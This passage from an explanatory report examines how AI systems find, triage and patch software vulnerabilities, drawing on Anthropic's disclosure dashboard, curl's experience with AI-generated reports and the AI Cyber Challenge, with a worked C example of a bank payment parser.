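The trials so far mostly involve attacks on running systems, while checking the bank's parser means reading its code. The best comparison on code comes from *smart contracts*, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Their owners often pay for public contests in which anyone can report flaws. *Shuttle* (2026) describes entering an AI system called LucidScan in one of these contests against 896 researchers. LucidScan found 34 of the 72 flaws that the organisers confirmed as medium or high severity, including 6 of the 8 rated high. Of its 84 submissions, 78 (93%) were valid, and it came third overall.

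The 47% is a better estimate of recall than anything from the ARTEMIS study's university network, because hundreds of searchers will have missed less than ten did. It is probably still too high, since the 72 flaws are only those that somebody found. The system's own developers reported the result and do not name the contest, and some of the human entrants may have used AI as well.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), a study of agents on smart contracts from earlier in the year, is more cautious. It recommends using agents for a first pass to catch the easy flaws, and human auditors for flaws that depend on how a particular financial product works, which agents consistently missed. LucidScan's result casts some doubt on how consistently agents miss such flaws. One of its high-severity finds, which only 13 of the 896 researchers reported, involved an automatic adjustment in a trading pool backed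 by loans, which sounds very much like a flaw of this kind. But LucidScan also missed more than half of the medium-severity flaws, so an owner who relied on it alone would have left many flaws unrepaired.

There is less evidence on how AI assistants affect people who work on code. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) proposes a controlled trial in which developers diagnose and repair flaws with and without a language model. The hypothesis is that the model will save time but make the repairs less secure, and that developers will still consider it helpful.

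### The trials side by side

A dash in the table means the trial gives no comparable figure. In contests with flags, this is usually because nobody had to check false reports.

| Trial | Target | People | System | Findings | False positives | Cost of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Live network, about 8,000 machines | 10 professionals | ARTEMIS, mixed models | System 9; people 3 to 13 each | System 2 of 11; people 2 of 71, including a duplicate | $59 an hour |
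| Lin and colleagues | Same | Same | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | System 6 | 5 of 11, including a duplicate | $18 an hour |
| Aguirre and colleagues; Sperisen and colleagues | Multi-step attacks | 157 non-experts, half with AI | Claude Code, tested later | System solved all; people almost none of the harder ones | – | Under $20 in total |
| Tang and colleagues | 17 contest tasks | Mostly students, with AI assistant | Best of 12 agent set-ups | System 12 of 17, second place | – | $96.32 in total |
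| *Shuttle* (developers' own trial) | Smart-contract code | 896 researchers | LucidScan | System 34 of 72, third place | 6 of 84 | – |
| NeuroGrid, from Help Net Security (vendor-run) | 36 contest tasks | 958 teams | 120 AI teams | At least one solved: AI 73%, people 46% | – | – |
| Wiz (vendor-run) | 10 web tasks | 1 tester | Three 2025 models | System 9, tester 10 | – | Under $10 per success |
| XBOW (vendor-run) | 104 web tasks | 5 professionals | XBOW | System level with best tester, at 85% | – | – |

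### Measured times and estimated times

Claims about how agents compare with people often rest instead on estimates of how long tasks would take an expert. Researchers use these times to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By this method, two models from early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Ten security professionals helped to calibrate the human times for 291 of the tasks, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also estimates how long an expert would need for each task in one of its test suites. If such estimates are double the true times, the task length calculated for a model will also be double what it should be.

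Some of the times are real measurements. Cybench records how long the first team took to solve each task in the original contest, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Peters (2025) acknowledges in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* that this is the fastest time in a group, not the time a typical expert would need. A model that can solve tasks with a first-solve time of one hour may therefore be doing work that would take most analysts much longer.

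Even with an accurate estimate of how long a task takes people, the bank would not know which tasks to hand over to a machine. AISI cautions that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. The web page that let attackers take control of a Windows computer was among the easiest flaws on the university network, and most of the professionals found it. An estimate based on human effort would therefore have put it among the first tasks to leave to a machine.

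## Human triage of machine findings

ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings from the university network, few enough for the researchers to check every one. Anthropic's Claude models have produced nearly 38,000 candidate findings in open-source software, and outside analysts have reviewed about a sixth of them.

### What a triage analyst does

Suppose an agent reports the missing length check in the bank's payment parser. The analyst first runs the agent's test message to see whether the parser crashes. A sanitizer makes this step fairly mechanical. The analyst then traces where payment messages come from, because a flaw that no outsider can reach is less urgent.

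The reviewer next checks the open-source project's threat model, which sets out whom the software trusts and what it leaves to its users. If the library's documentation says that callers must check the length of the note before passing a message to the parser, the parser is behaving as documented and the maintainer will probably close the report. The bank still has to make sure that its own code does the check.

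The analyst also looks for earlier reports of the same flaw. Public records are incomplete because developers fix many flaws without announcing them. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) warns that a language model can present one of these silently fixed flaws as a new discovery, and that there may be no public record showing otherwise. If the finding passes these checks, the analyst rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer.

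Analysts used to be able to judge a report partly by its writing, because a well-written one usually came from someone who had done careful work. A model can now write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, so analysts have to test whether the reported flaw is real.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The most detailed public record of triage on this scale is the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for flaws its models find in open-source projects. Six outside security firms do the triage. These are the counts for 2 November 2026:

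| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | – |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reported | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
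| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported, 1.7% of candidates |

The firms rejected only 367 findings, so rejection explains very little of the drop. About 28,400 candidates had gone to neither a firm nor a maintainer. Another 4,147 had passed review but not reached a maintainer. Some of these were duplicates that didn't need reporting, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report many flaws it knows are real.

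Some of the labels are easy to misread. Anthropic has told maintainers about the 5,087 findings it calls "disclosed", but not necessarily the public, as Coopersmith pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied. A patch counts once the maintainer releases it, even if few users have installed it.

### What the 94.2% measures

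Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if a firm judged the flaw real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A maintainer may decline to fix a real flaw because it falls outside the threat model or sits in code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic says it relies on the firms because maintainers give their verdicts much later, and it acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes. It considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure.

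The rate also covers only the findings that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic prioritizes those of critical and high severity. In the May figures, the firms had confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 findings. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), Echo, which sells software supply-chain security, thought the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample, so the rate might only show how good the best candidates were.

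If only half of the 31,590 candidates that the firms had not reviewed by November were real, the true positive rate for all candidates would be 57%, but the dashboard would still show 94.2%. The firms could estimate the rate for the unreviewed candidates to within about five percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 400.

### Reports that skipped the firms

Nearly two-thirds of the reports (3,225 of 5,087) went to maintainers without a firm checking them first, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for untriaged findings. Anthropic warns that these unchecked reports may include false positives. Comparing the outcomes of untriaged and triaged reports would give some idea of how useful triage is.

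Anthropic's public ledger allows part of this comparison. It has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. An entry starts as a *hash*, a code computed from the finding's details, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered them. Once the report has gone out, Anthropic adds the finding's status and severity ratings. A rating from a firm exists only if a firm reviewed the finding, so an outsider could compare how many findings had been patched among those a firm reviewed and those no firm reviewed.

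The groups differ in their severity ratings, however. As of May, Mythos Preview had rated only 175 of the 1,129 direct reports (16%) as high or critical, according to Anthropic. Among the firm-reviewed findings whose ratings Anthropic compared in November, Claude had rated 77% as high or critical. Maintainers presumably patch high and critical findings first, so a fair comparison would have to match findings by severity.

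It would also have to show which reports the maintainers rejected, and the ledger is little help with that. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists no status for a rejected report. Anthropic would presumably mark a false finding as withdrawn, but an entry withdrawn before publication shows only its hash and a date, so outsiders can't tell whether a firm had checked the finding.

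### VulnCheck's criticism and Anthropic's corrections

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and analysis, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with other organisations' lists. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, its researcher Garrity (2026) counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones in the ledger in September. He said this made him question the true positive rate, which was then 91.4%. He also noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches, more than twice as many as the ledger.

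How many of the 245 withdrawn entries were false findings is unknown, because there is no count for each reason for withdrawal. Anthropic withdraws an entry if the finding was retracted or already known, but also if an edit to the details produces a new hash and therefore a new entry. Fixes were also bound to be few at first, because maintainers need time to write them.

Anthropic's later corrections support part of the criticism. On 2 November it published lower totals than in October for reports overall, acknowledged reports and direct reports. It explained that many reported findings had duplicated its other findings, and that it had stopped counting some withdrawn ones. Some maintainers had therefore spent time on the same flaw twice. The total for reports sent after a firm's review did not fall, which suggests that most of the duplicates were sent without such a review, although new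 reports could have offset any removals from that total.

### Disagreement about severity

Garrity also compared severity ratings. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

The 27 findings that had CVE IDs in May show the same tendency. Mythos Preview had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one, according to Help Net Security, and only one of its eight critical ratings held. One of the seven that did not hold was for a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs and tracks software workflows. Mythos Preview described an attacker taking control of other users' workflows. The maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would first need to control a part of the system that already held a privileged internal credential. It is hard to tell from source code how likely that is.

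The outside firms agree with Claude much more often. In Anthropic's November comparison of 1,868 findings, their ratings matched Claude's exactly in 88.0% of cases. Agreement was lowest in the most serious category, where the firms confirmed 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (56%).

This comparison may overstate how well Claude rates severity, because it covers only findings on the ledger. In May, the firms kept a high or critical rating for 69% of the valid findings that Mythos Preview had rated that way. The figure was 96% in the November comparison. Claude may have become better at rating severity, but Anthropic also reports the most serious findings first, so many findings that the firms downgraded have probably not reached the ledger yet.

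People also disagree with each other about severity, so a maintainer's disagreement with Claude doesn't prove that Claude was wrong. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers settled on medium. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines similar differences between scores from the US National Vulnerability Database and scores from the organisations that issue CVE IDs. Still, Claude tended to overstate severity. It did so in 169 of its 225 disagreements with the firms, which is too many to put down to random variation between raters alone. A bank that worked through findings in order of Claude's ratings would spend some of its first days on flaws that could wait.

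### curl

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool and library that runs in billions of devices, has described triage from the receiving end. From 2019, curl paid people who reported vulnerabilities, spending a little over $90,000 on 81 real ones. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025 about a fifth of the year's submissions were "AI slop", and only about 5% of submissions had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. The project ended the payments early in 2026. In a post excerpted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*, Stenberg described the mental toll of these submissions and the time it took to debunk them.

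The worthless reports then largely stopped. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the change to March and says that almost every report now involved AI but slop was no longer a problem. The payments ended and the models improved at about the same time, so it is hard to know which mattered more.

In May, the curl project received a Mythos Preview scan that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says the security team spent some hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives because they described limitations already mentioned in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The system had rechecked each finding against the source code before reporting it, but that kind of check can't catch a finding that describes the code correctly and treats a documented limitation as a vulnerability.

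The scan's recall was also limited. A later community effort led to a release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects at their request, sent curl 45 more reports in one email. The maintainers needed several days to assess them. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

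Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified real faults, but only 5 (11%) identified vulnerabilities. The 91% is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, which also includes some real bugs that maintainers would not treat as vulnerabilities. The 11% would be unfair as a general estimate because Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity, and curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, partly to reduce its workload.

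In September, one of Anthropic's researchers had used the same scanner to find a more serious flaw, which could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run commands on a user's machine. Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. If the maintainers had responded to the earlier false findings by ignoring AI reports, they would have missed it.

### Triage as a filter and as a delay

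Triage protects maintainers, who often receive more findings than they have time to handle. curl's maintainers were so overloaded that they refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Since late October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that others can help, although this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. Anthropic says some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. If it sent out all 28,400 remaining candidates now and 94.2% were real, volunteers would still have to identify about 1,650 false ones.

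Real flaws stay open while they wait in the queue, and someone else may find them. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) estimated in June that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace so far. Garrity also found 18 flaws in the ledger that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people do sometimes find flaws first, and the next person to do so may be an attacker.

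The backlog has grown since then. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of candidates rose by 14,947, while the firms reviewed 4,476, less than a third as many. At that rate, the firms would need nearly three years to review the candidates not yet reviewed or reported, even if the models found nothing more.

Faster triage alone would probably not close many of these flaws soon, because the later stages are slow too. By November, maintainers had received 4,458 reports for which Anthropic knew of no patch. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, a move TNW (2026) linked to patching not keeping up with discovery. Triage can be quick once someone looks at a serious flaw. curl's team confirmed the September flaw within hours but released the repaired version four weeks later, even though it had shortened its release cycle by two weeks.

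The delay is most dangerous when it leaves a serious flaw unreviewed. Reviewing the highest-rated findings first reduces this risk if the model's ratings are good enough. In the November comparison, the firms raised 38 of the 438 findings that Claude had rated medium or low (9%) to high or critical. The share of such underrated findings in the backlog is probably lower, because Anthropic reports serious findings first, which made those 38 more likely to reach the ledger. Still, a bank that never checked the lower-rated findings would probably miss some serious flaws, so it should at least review a random sample of them.

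### Triage tasks that machines can do

Machines have progressed furthest in reproducing faults. Stenberg says reports now often include a good demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work. Machines are less good at explaining the problem. He finds the reports far too long and prefers those that open with a short summary written by a person.

Researchers have also measured how well machines filter out false alarms. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) trained models to sort an analyser's warnings about packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Two of the models had F1 scores of 0.886 and 0.904. The F1 score combines the true positive rate (P) and recall (R) in one number:

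F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These scores are less impressive than they seem, because 137 of the 189 test cases were exploitable and only 52 were harmless. A program that called every case exploitable would have a precision of 137/189 = 0.725 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.84. The task would also be harder with an analyser that produced more false alarms.

Filtering can discard real flaws even when it correctly rejects a warning. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), which tested language-model agents on this task, points out that the same code may contain a different vulnerability from the one the warning describes. If the agent simply closes the warning, nobody will look there. The study included only 50 real-world warnings, and one author did most of the labelling.

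Older models did badly at deciding how urgently to act. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested four of them on 41,472 cases each and compared their recommendations with a public reference set. The best, Gemini Flash 1.5, was right in 54% of cases and recommended too little urgency in 12%. The worst was right in 19%. Newer models may well do better, but Claude's trouble with critical ratings suggests that the problem persists.

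There is no comparable error rate for duplicate detection, though Anthropic's November correction shows that its process had missed many duplicates. Matching two reports is harder than comparing their text, because one missing check can cause crashes in several places and each crash can produce a separate report.

People can do some of the triage before the search begins by writing a threat model. In August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, used Anthropic's Mythos 5 to scan 230 code repositories in three days. Teams responsible for more than 180 repositories had first written threat models, and the foundation's security staff had checked each one against the code. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), scans that used these documents cost about a fifth less than scans without them and produced fewer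 findings outside the threat model. The foundation reports few false positives but gives no rate, and Anthropic donated the computing capacity, so the cost saving is better supported than the gain in accuracy.

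## How automated systems write and test patches

Maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them. Attaching a patch to each report could speed this up, because the maintainer would judge a change instead of writing one. But a patch that looks right and isn't can be worse than none, since the maintainer will close the report and stop looking for the flaw. Automated systems therefore test their patches before offering them.

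### One flaw, two patches

Suppose the bank's parser handles refunds as well as payments and uses the same function to copy the note for both. In simplified C, the code is:

```c
int copy_note(char *note, const char *src, size_t len) {
    memcpy(note, src, len);      /* copies len bytes, unchecked */
    return ACCEPT;
}

int read_payment(struct payment *p, struct message *m) {
    return copy_note(p->note, m->note, m->note_len);
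}

int read_refund(struct refund *r, struct message *m) {
    return copy_note(r->note, m->note, m->note_len);
}
```

In this example, each stored note has room for 140 bytes, and earlier code has checked that each message matches its stated length. An agent has found that a payment with a 4,000-byte note crashes the parser, and this message is the proof of vulnerability. Nobody has tested a refund with an overlong note.

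A *payment-only patch* adds a check to `read_payment`:

```c
int read_payment(struct payment *p, struct message *m) {
    if (m->note_len > 140)
        return REFUSE;
    return copy_note(p->note, m->note, m->note_len);
}
```

A *shared patch* puts the check in `copy_note` instead:

```c
int copy_note(char *note, const char *src, size_t len) {
    if (len > 140)
        return REFUSE;
    memcpy(note, src, len);
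    return ACCEPT;
}
```

Both patches stop the known crash. But the payment-only patch still lets an overlong refund reach `memcpy` unchecked, so an attacker can exploit the same flaw by sending a refund instead of a payment.

### The patching loop

The seven systems in the AI Cyber Challenge final all used roughly the same loop, according to Zhang and colleagues. Each system looked for the cause of a crash, proposed a change and tested it, then tried again if a test failed.

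To *locate the cause*, the system starts from the sanitizer's report. In the example, the report would show an illegal write in `copy_note`, called by `read_payment`. It would not include `read_refund`, which the proof never used. A program can also crash far from the mistake that caused the crash. Four of the seven systems had a separate component for finding the cause, and three of them could use several proofs at once. If the agent had both a payment and a refund that crashed the parser, it could more easily see that the problem lay in the function they share.

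A language model then proposes a change. The winning team, Team Atlanta, ran eight patching agents with different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks.

*Compiling* the program catches patches that contain syntax errors or call functions that don't exist, but it doesn't test how the patched program behaves. It can also take up much of the available time. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, took about eight minutes to build. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and it failed to patch a Wireshark flaw that one of its agents could patch under laboratory conditions.

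The system next *replays the proof of vulnerability*. Both example patches pass because they refuse the 4,000-byte payment message. This is good evidence that the patches block that message, but very little evidence of how they handle others.

*Running the existing tests* shows whether ordinary messages still work. Both patches would probably pass again, because tests written before anyone knew of the flaw are unlikely to include an overlong refund. Six of the seven systems ran these tests.

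*Fuzzing again* can find routes to the flaw that the proof did not use. A fuzzer might turn the original payment into a refund and crash the parser, but only if its harness accepts refunds. If the harness calls `read_payment` directly, the fuzzer will never reach the remaining flaw. The results also depend on how long the fuzzer runs. One team, Shellphish, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, while another, FuzzingBrain, fuzzed for 25 seconds and only tested patches it had written without a proof this way.

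When a check fails, the system revises the patch, usually by giving the model the failed version and the error message. This helps it correct mistakes, but with enough attempts it may also arrive at a wrong patch that happens to pass. One protection is to hold some tests back until the end. Team Atlanta's and FuzzingBrain's systems used a single proof of the vulnerability while writing a patch and tried others before submitting it. This was done to save time, but it also meant the final check included inputs the model had not used when writing the patch.

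| Check | Payment-only patch | Shared patch |
|---|---|---|
| Program compiles | Yes | Yes |
| Payment, 4,000-byte note | Refused | Refused |
| Payment, 140-byte note | Accepted | Accepted |
| Refund, 20-byte note | Accepted | Accepted |
| Refund, 4,000-byte note | Writes outside its memory | Refused |

If the available tests cover only the first four rows, both patches are plausible. Only the shared patch is correct, and only if the bank wants to reject overlong notes rather than shorten them.

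### Comparing versions, second opinions and proofs

*Differential testing* runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and reports any differences. The old version supplies the expected results, so nobody has to write them down. If a programmer had written "less than 140" by mistake, a comparison that included a 140-byte note would reveal the error. Someone still has to decide which differences are intended, since a correct patch also changes what happens to a 141-byte note. The method also misses anything the patch should have changed but didn't. For example, the old parser and the one with the payment-only patch make the same illegal write on an overlong refund, so the comparison shows no difference.

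A *second model* can review the patch, as happened in three of the seven systems. Team Atlanta's checked whether the patch fixed the root cause, and the other two checked whether it was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects. A reviewer that looked up every use of `copy_note` would find the refund route without needing a test for it. But a model's approval doesn't prove that the patch works, and a reviewer similar to the model that wrote the patch may misread the code in the same way. Its objections are more useful if they come with a test that the system can run, in this case an overlong refund.

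Several systems can also write competing patches. OSS-CRS, an open-source framework that came out of the competition, runs the systems together and selects the patch most likely to be correct. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the selected patches are correct at least as often as those of the best single system. Human review is still needed, because the same research found that 20–40% of AI-written patches were wrong despite passing every automated check.

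*Formal proof* can cover every possible input. It requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. For a message whose note has a stated length of *n* bytes, the specification might be:

n ≤ 140 ⇒ the parser accepts the message and stores exactly those n bytes

n > 140 ⇒ the parser refuses the message and stores nothing

A proof tool tries to show that no payment or refund can break either rule. It would reject the payment-only patch because a refund with a 141-byte note breaks the second rule.

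Writing a good specification is difficult. "The parser never writes outside the note's memory" is a simpler rule and needs no knowledge of banking, but a parser that refused every payment would satisfy it. A proof also depends on its assumptions. The example assumes that earlier code checks whether each message contains as many bytes as it claims. Without that check, a message could claim 140 bytes but contain only 10, and the parser would fill the rest of the note with 130 bytes from neighbouring memory, which might hold another customer's details. The proof would be valid, but it would not apply to the real system. Somebody who knows the system therefore has to check both the rules and the assumptions. Zhang and colleagues do not list formal proof among the patch checks for the seven systems.

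### The AI Cyber Challenge

Zhang and colleagues describe the August 2025 final as the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis until then. Forty-two teams had competed for its seven places. Each finalist received $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in language-model credits. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects and gave the systems 12 hours to examine a whole codebase or 6 hours to examine a recent change. The rules prohibited human interaction with the systems during scoring.

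A patch was worth up to 6 points, a proof of vulnerability up to 2, and a correct verdict on a static analyser's warning up to 1. These values fell by half over the time allowed. Systems could also earn points for a *bundle*, which linked a patch to the proof and warning for the same flaw.

Systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, compared with two hours in the 2024 semifinal. Some successful patches were a single line, and one was more than 300 lines long.

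The published success rates differ because DARPA changed its count of the planted flaws. When Carney presented the results in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the count was 70, so the systems had found 77% (54/70) and patched 61% (43/70). DARPA later corrected the count to 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's announcement describes it as a share of the flaws that the systems identified. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they identified (43/54).

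These totals combine all seven systems, so a flaw counts as patched if any one of them patched it. A bank that ran only one of these systems should therefore expect a patch rate lower than 68%. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reports that its own system found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19.

The often-quoted $152 is Carney's figure for the cost of one successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, although that money also paid for searching and for several systems doing the same work. The $152 is hard to reconcile with this total, because Zhang and colleagues' figures imply about 430 accurate submissions, at an average of about $830 each. The lower figure may include duplicate successes, since one system produced more than 1,200 proofs for a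 single flaw, or it may leave out some of the spending. Neither the $152 nor the $830 covers the time a maintainer would need to review the results.

### How the organisers judged patches

A patch counted as inaccurate if it did not apply to the code, did not compile or did not stop any proof of vulnerability. To earn points, it had to stop every proof of the flaw it claimed to fix, including those from the organisers and the other six teams. This is a much better test than replaying a system's own proof. If a rival had submitted a proof that used an overlong refund, the payment-only patch would have failed.

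A patch that broke a project's functional tests earned no points but did not count as inaccurate. The organisers reasoned that systems might not have access to all of the tests, and that the project's usual testing would catch such a patch. Of the patches that passed, they credited the smallest set that fixed all the flaws and counted the rest as inaccurate.

They then reduced a system's score on each challenge according to *r*, its share of accurate submissions, by multiplying the score by:

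1 − (1 − r)⁴

A system with half its submissions wrong would lose only about 6% of its points. The organisers chose a lenient formula to encourage experiments, but a maintainer who had to read every patch would mind the wrong ones much more. Even so, Theori's system lost 16.3 points to the penalty and finished third instead of second.

Patch accuracy varied widely. Shellphish's system was accurate on all 11 of its counted patches, Team Atlanta's on 84% of 37, Theori's on 32% of 63 and FuzzingBrain's on 23% of 60. Surplus patches also lower these figures, so a low figure doesn't mean that most of a system's patches contained bad code. The more accurate systems tended to test patches against several proofs, fuzz the patched program or have a model review the result. Shellphish's result is encouraging for its five minutes of fuzzing, but 11 patches are too few to show how much the fuzzing helped.

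The scoring did not fully test whether patches were correct, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that future competitions find ways to do so. For now, the 43 planted flaws are best described as having at least one plausible patch each, and probably fewer have a correct one.

### Where patches failed

Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to two simpler patching agents to gauge how hard they were to patch. Both agents ran the 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and received a working proof of each flaw and the sanitizer's report. Two reviewers independently examined the patches that compiled, stopped the proof from working and passed the functional tests. They rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other.

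Some of the rejected patches treated only the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent would often limit the number of repetitions without fixing the fault that caused the loop. The program would stop hanging, but a large, valid file might exceed the limit.

Other patches were incomplete, like the payment-only patch. The web-server library Mongoose keeps its code both in separate files and in one combined file. The sanitizer's reports pointed to the separate files, so the agents patched those and missed the combined one.

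Some patches removed the flaw but changed what the program did. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the conversion of each pixel depends on its neighbours. Differential testing could have caught this if the test images showed the effect. Another patch, meant to stop a malicious archive from writing files outside its own folder, also rewrote the links inside harmless archives when it should only have checked them.

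A few patches introduced new faults, such as a memory leak. Others failed because the agents lacked the necessary subject knowledge. When patching one Wireshark flaw, the agents confused the length stated in a network packet, which an attacker can falsify, with the length the program had verified.

Running the agents cost $341. Reviewing their patches took two person-weeks, which would cost about $4,800 at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for a security professional, or about 14 times as much as running the agents. A maintainer who already knew the code would presumably need less time than an outsider.

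The competition systems patched 16 flaws that neither simpler agent could. But the simpler agents patched nine that no competition system did, probably more because of operational failures in the competition systems than because of how well they wrote code. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped working partway through the final, and another team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. An operator could have restarted a stalled system or noticed that no patches were going out, so the ban on human help probably made the systems look worse than they would with even light supervision.

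Neither the competition systems nor the simpler agents produced a valid patch for seven of the Java flaws. Four of these were infinite loops, which are hard to locate because the program never crashes at a particular line.

### Real flaws and work with maintainers

The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and wrote 11 patches for them, according to DARPA's announcement. Carney adds that all 11 patches were for Java programs and that the systems wrote three of them without a proof. Without a proof to replay, a system can't confirm that a patch stops the flaw.

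Later counts are slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched, and Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, says an outside security firm reproduced 27 issues. Many were not very serious. In 14 of the 15 Java flaws that Zhang and colleagues list, the program ran out of memory or stack space. Woeste notes that some findings fell outside the projects' threat models. Users of the Apache POI library, for example, are told to expect any type of exception when it processes a document.

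After the final, DARPA offered the teams $1.4 million to use their systems on important software and work with its maintainers. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which does not report how many of the teams' patches the maintainers accepted.

Two teams' own totals show roughly how often findings get fixed. FuzzingBrain reports 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36 (58%). Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and Woeste reports that 9 of these (36%) now have fixes and that maintainers have confirmed another 8. These totals may not cover the same period or findings as DARPA's 83. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without using the machine's patch, so the share of findings that led to an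 accepted machine-written patch could be lower than either percentage.

The dashboard for Patch the Planet, a larger project run by Trail of Bits, has the same limitation. It does not separate machine-written fixes from human ones or show how many fixes maintainers turned down. In late October 2026, it listed 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them (23%), and fixes for another 213 were waiting for a decision.

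### Patching systems now in use

Google DeepMind introduced its patching agent, CodeMender, in October 2025. It combines most of the methods described above, including fuzzing, differential testing and the kind of solver that proof tools use, according to The Decoder's *Google's CodeMender is designed to automatically find and fix security flaws*. A model also judges whether each change preserves the program's functions, and CodeMender revises the patch if the model finds a problem. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that, at the time, human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. Open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes during this research phase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, but the acceptance rate can't be calculated without the number that Google proposed.

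Since July 2026, CodeMender has also written patches for flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, explain that this patching service covers only memory-safety flaws in C and C++ that have already caused a crash during fuzzing. It tests that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. It sends no patches to projects that prohibit AI-written code, and any project can opt out.

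Google's engineers currently review the proposed patches before maintainers see them, which Kilian and Ingram call "a temporary measure" for the beta phase. If Google ends this review, the maintainer will be the first person to look at each patch, as already happens with the findings Anthropic sends out unchecked. Limiting the service to memory errors makes that safer because a crash is easy to replay, although replaying one would not have exposed the payment-only patch.

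Google also sells CodeMender to companies. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* says that the customer's developers review, approve and apply each patch. The product supports many programming languages, but Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* warns that results will vary outside the default set and that Google publishes no formal evaluation for each language. A bank would have to measure the error rate itself, for example by counting the patches its developers reject and those they approve but later have to repair.

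## How often patches are wrong, and how often reviewers notice

A bank that lets a tool write patches for its payment parser needs two rates to estimate how many faulty patches it will install. The first is the share of patches that pass the automatic checks but are wrong, and the second is the share of those that its reviewers catch. Researchers have measured the first rate several times since 2025. There is less evidence on the second, and most of it comes from experiments with ordinary code changes.

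### From passing the tests to being correct

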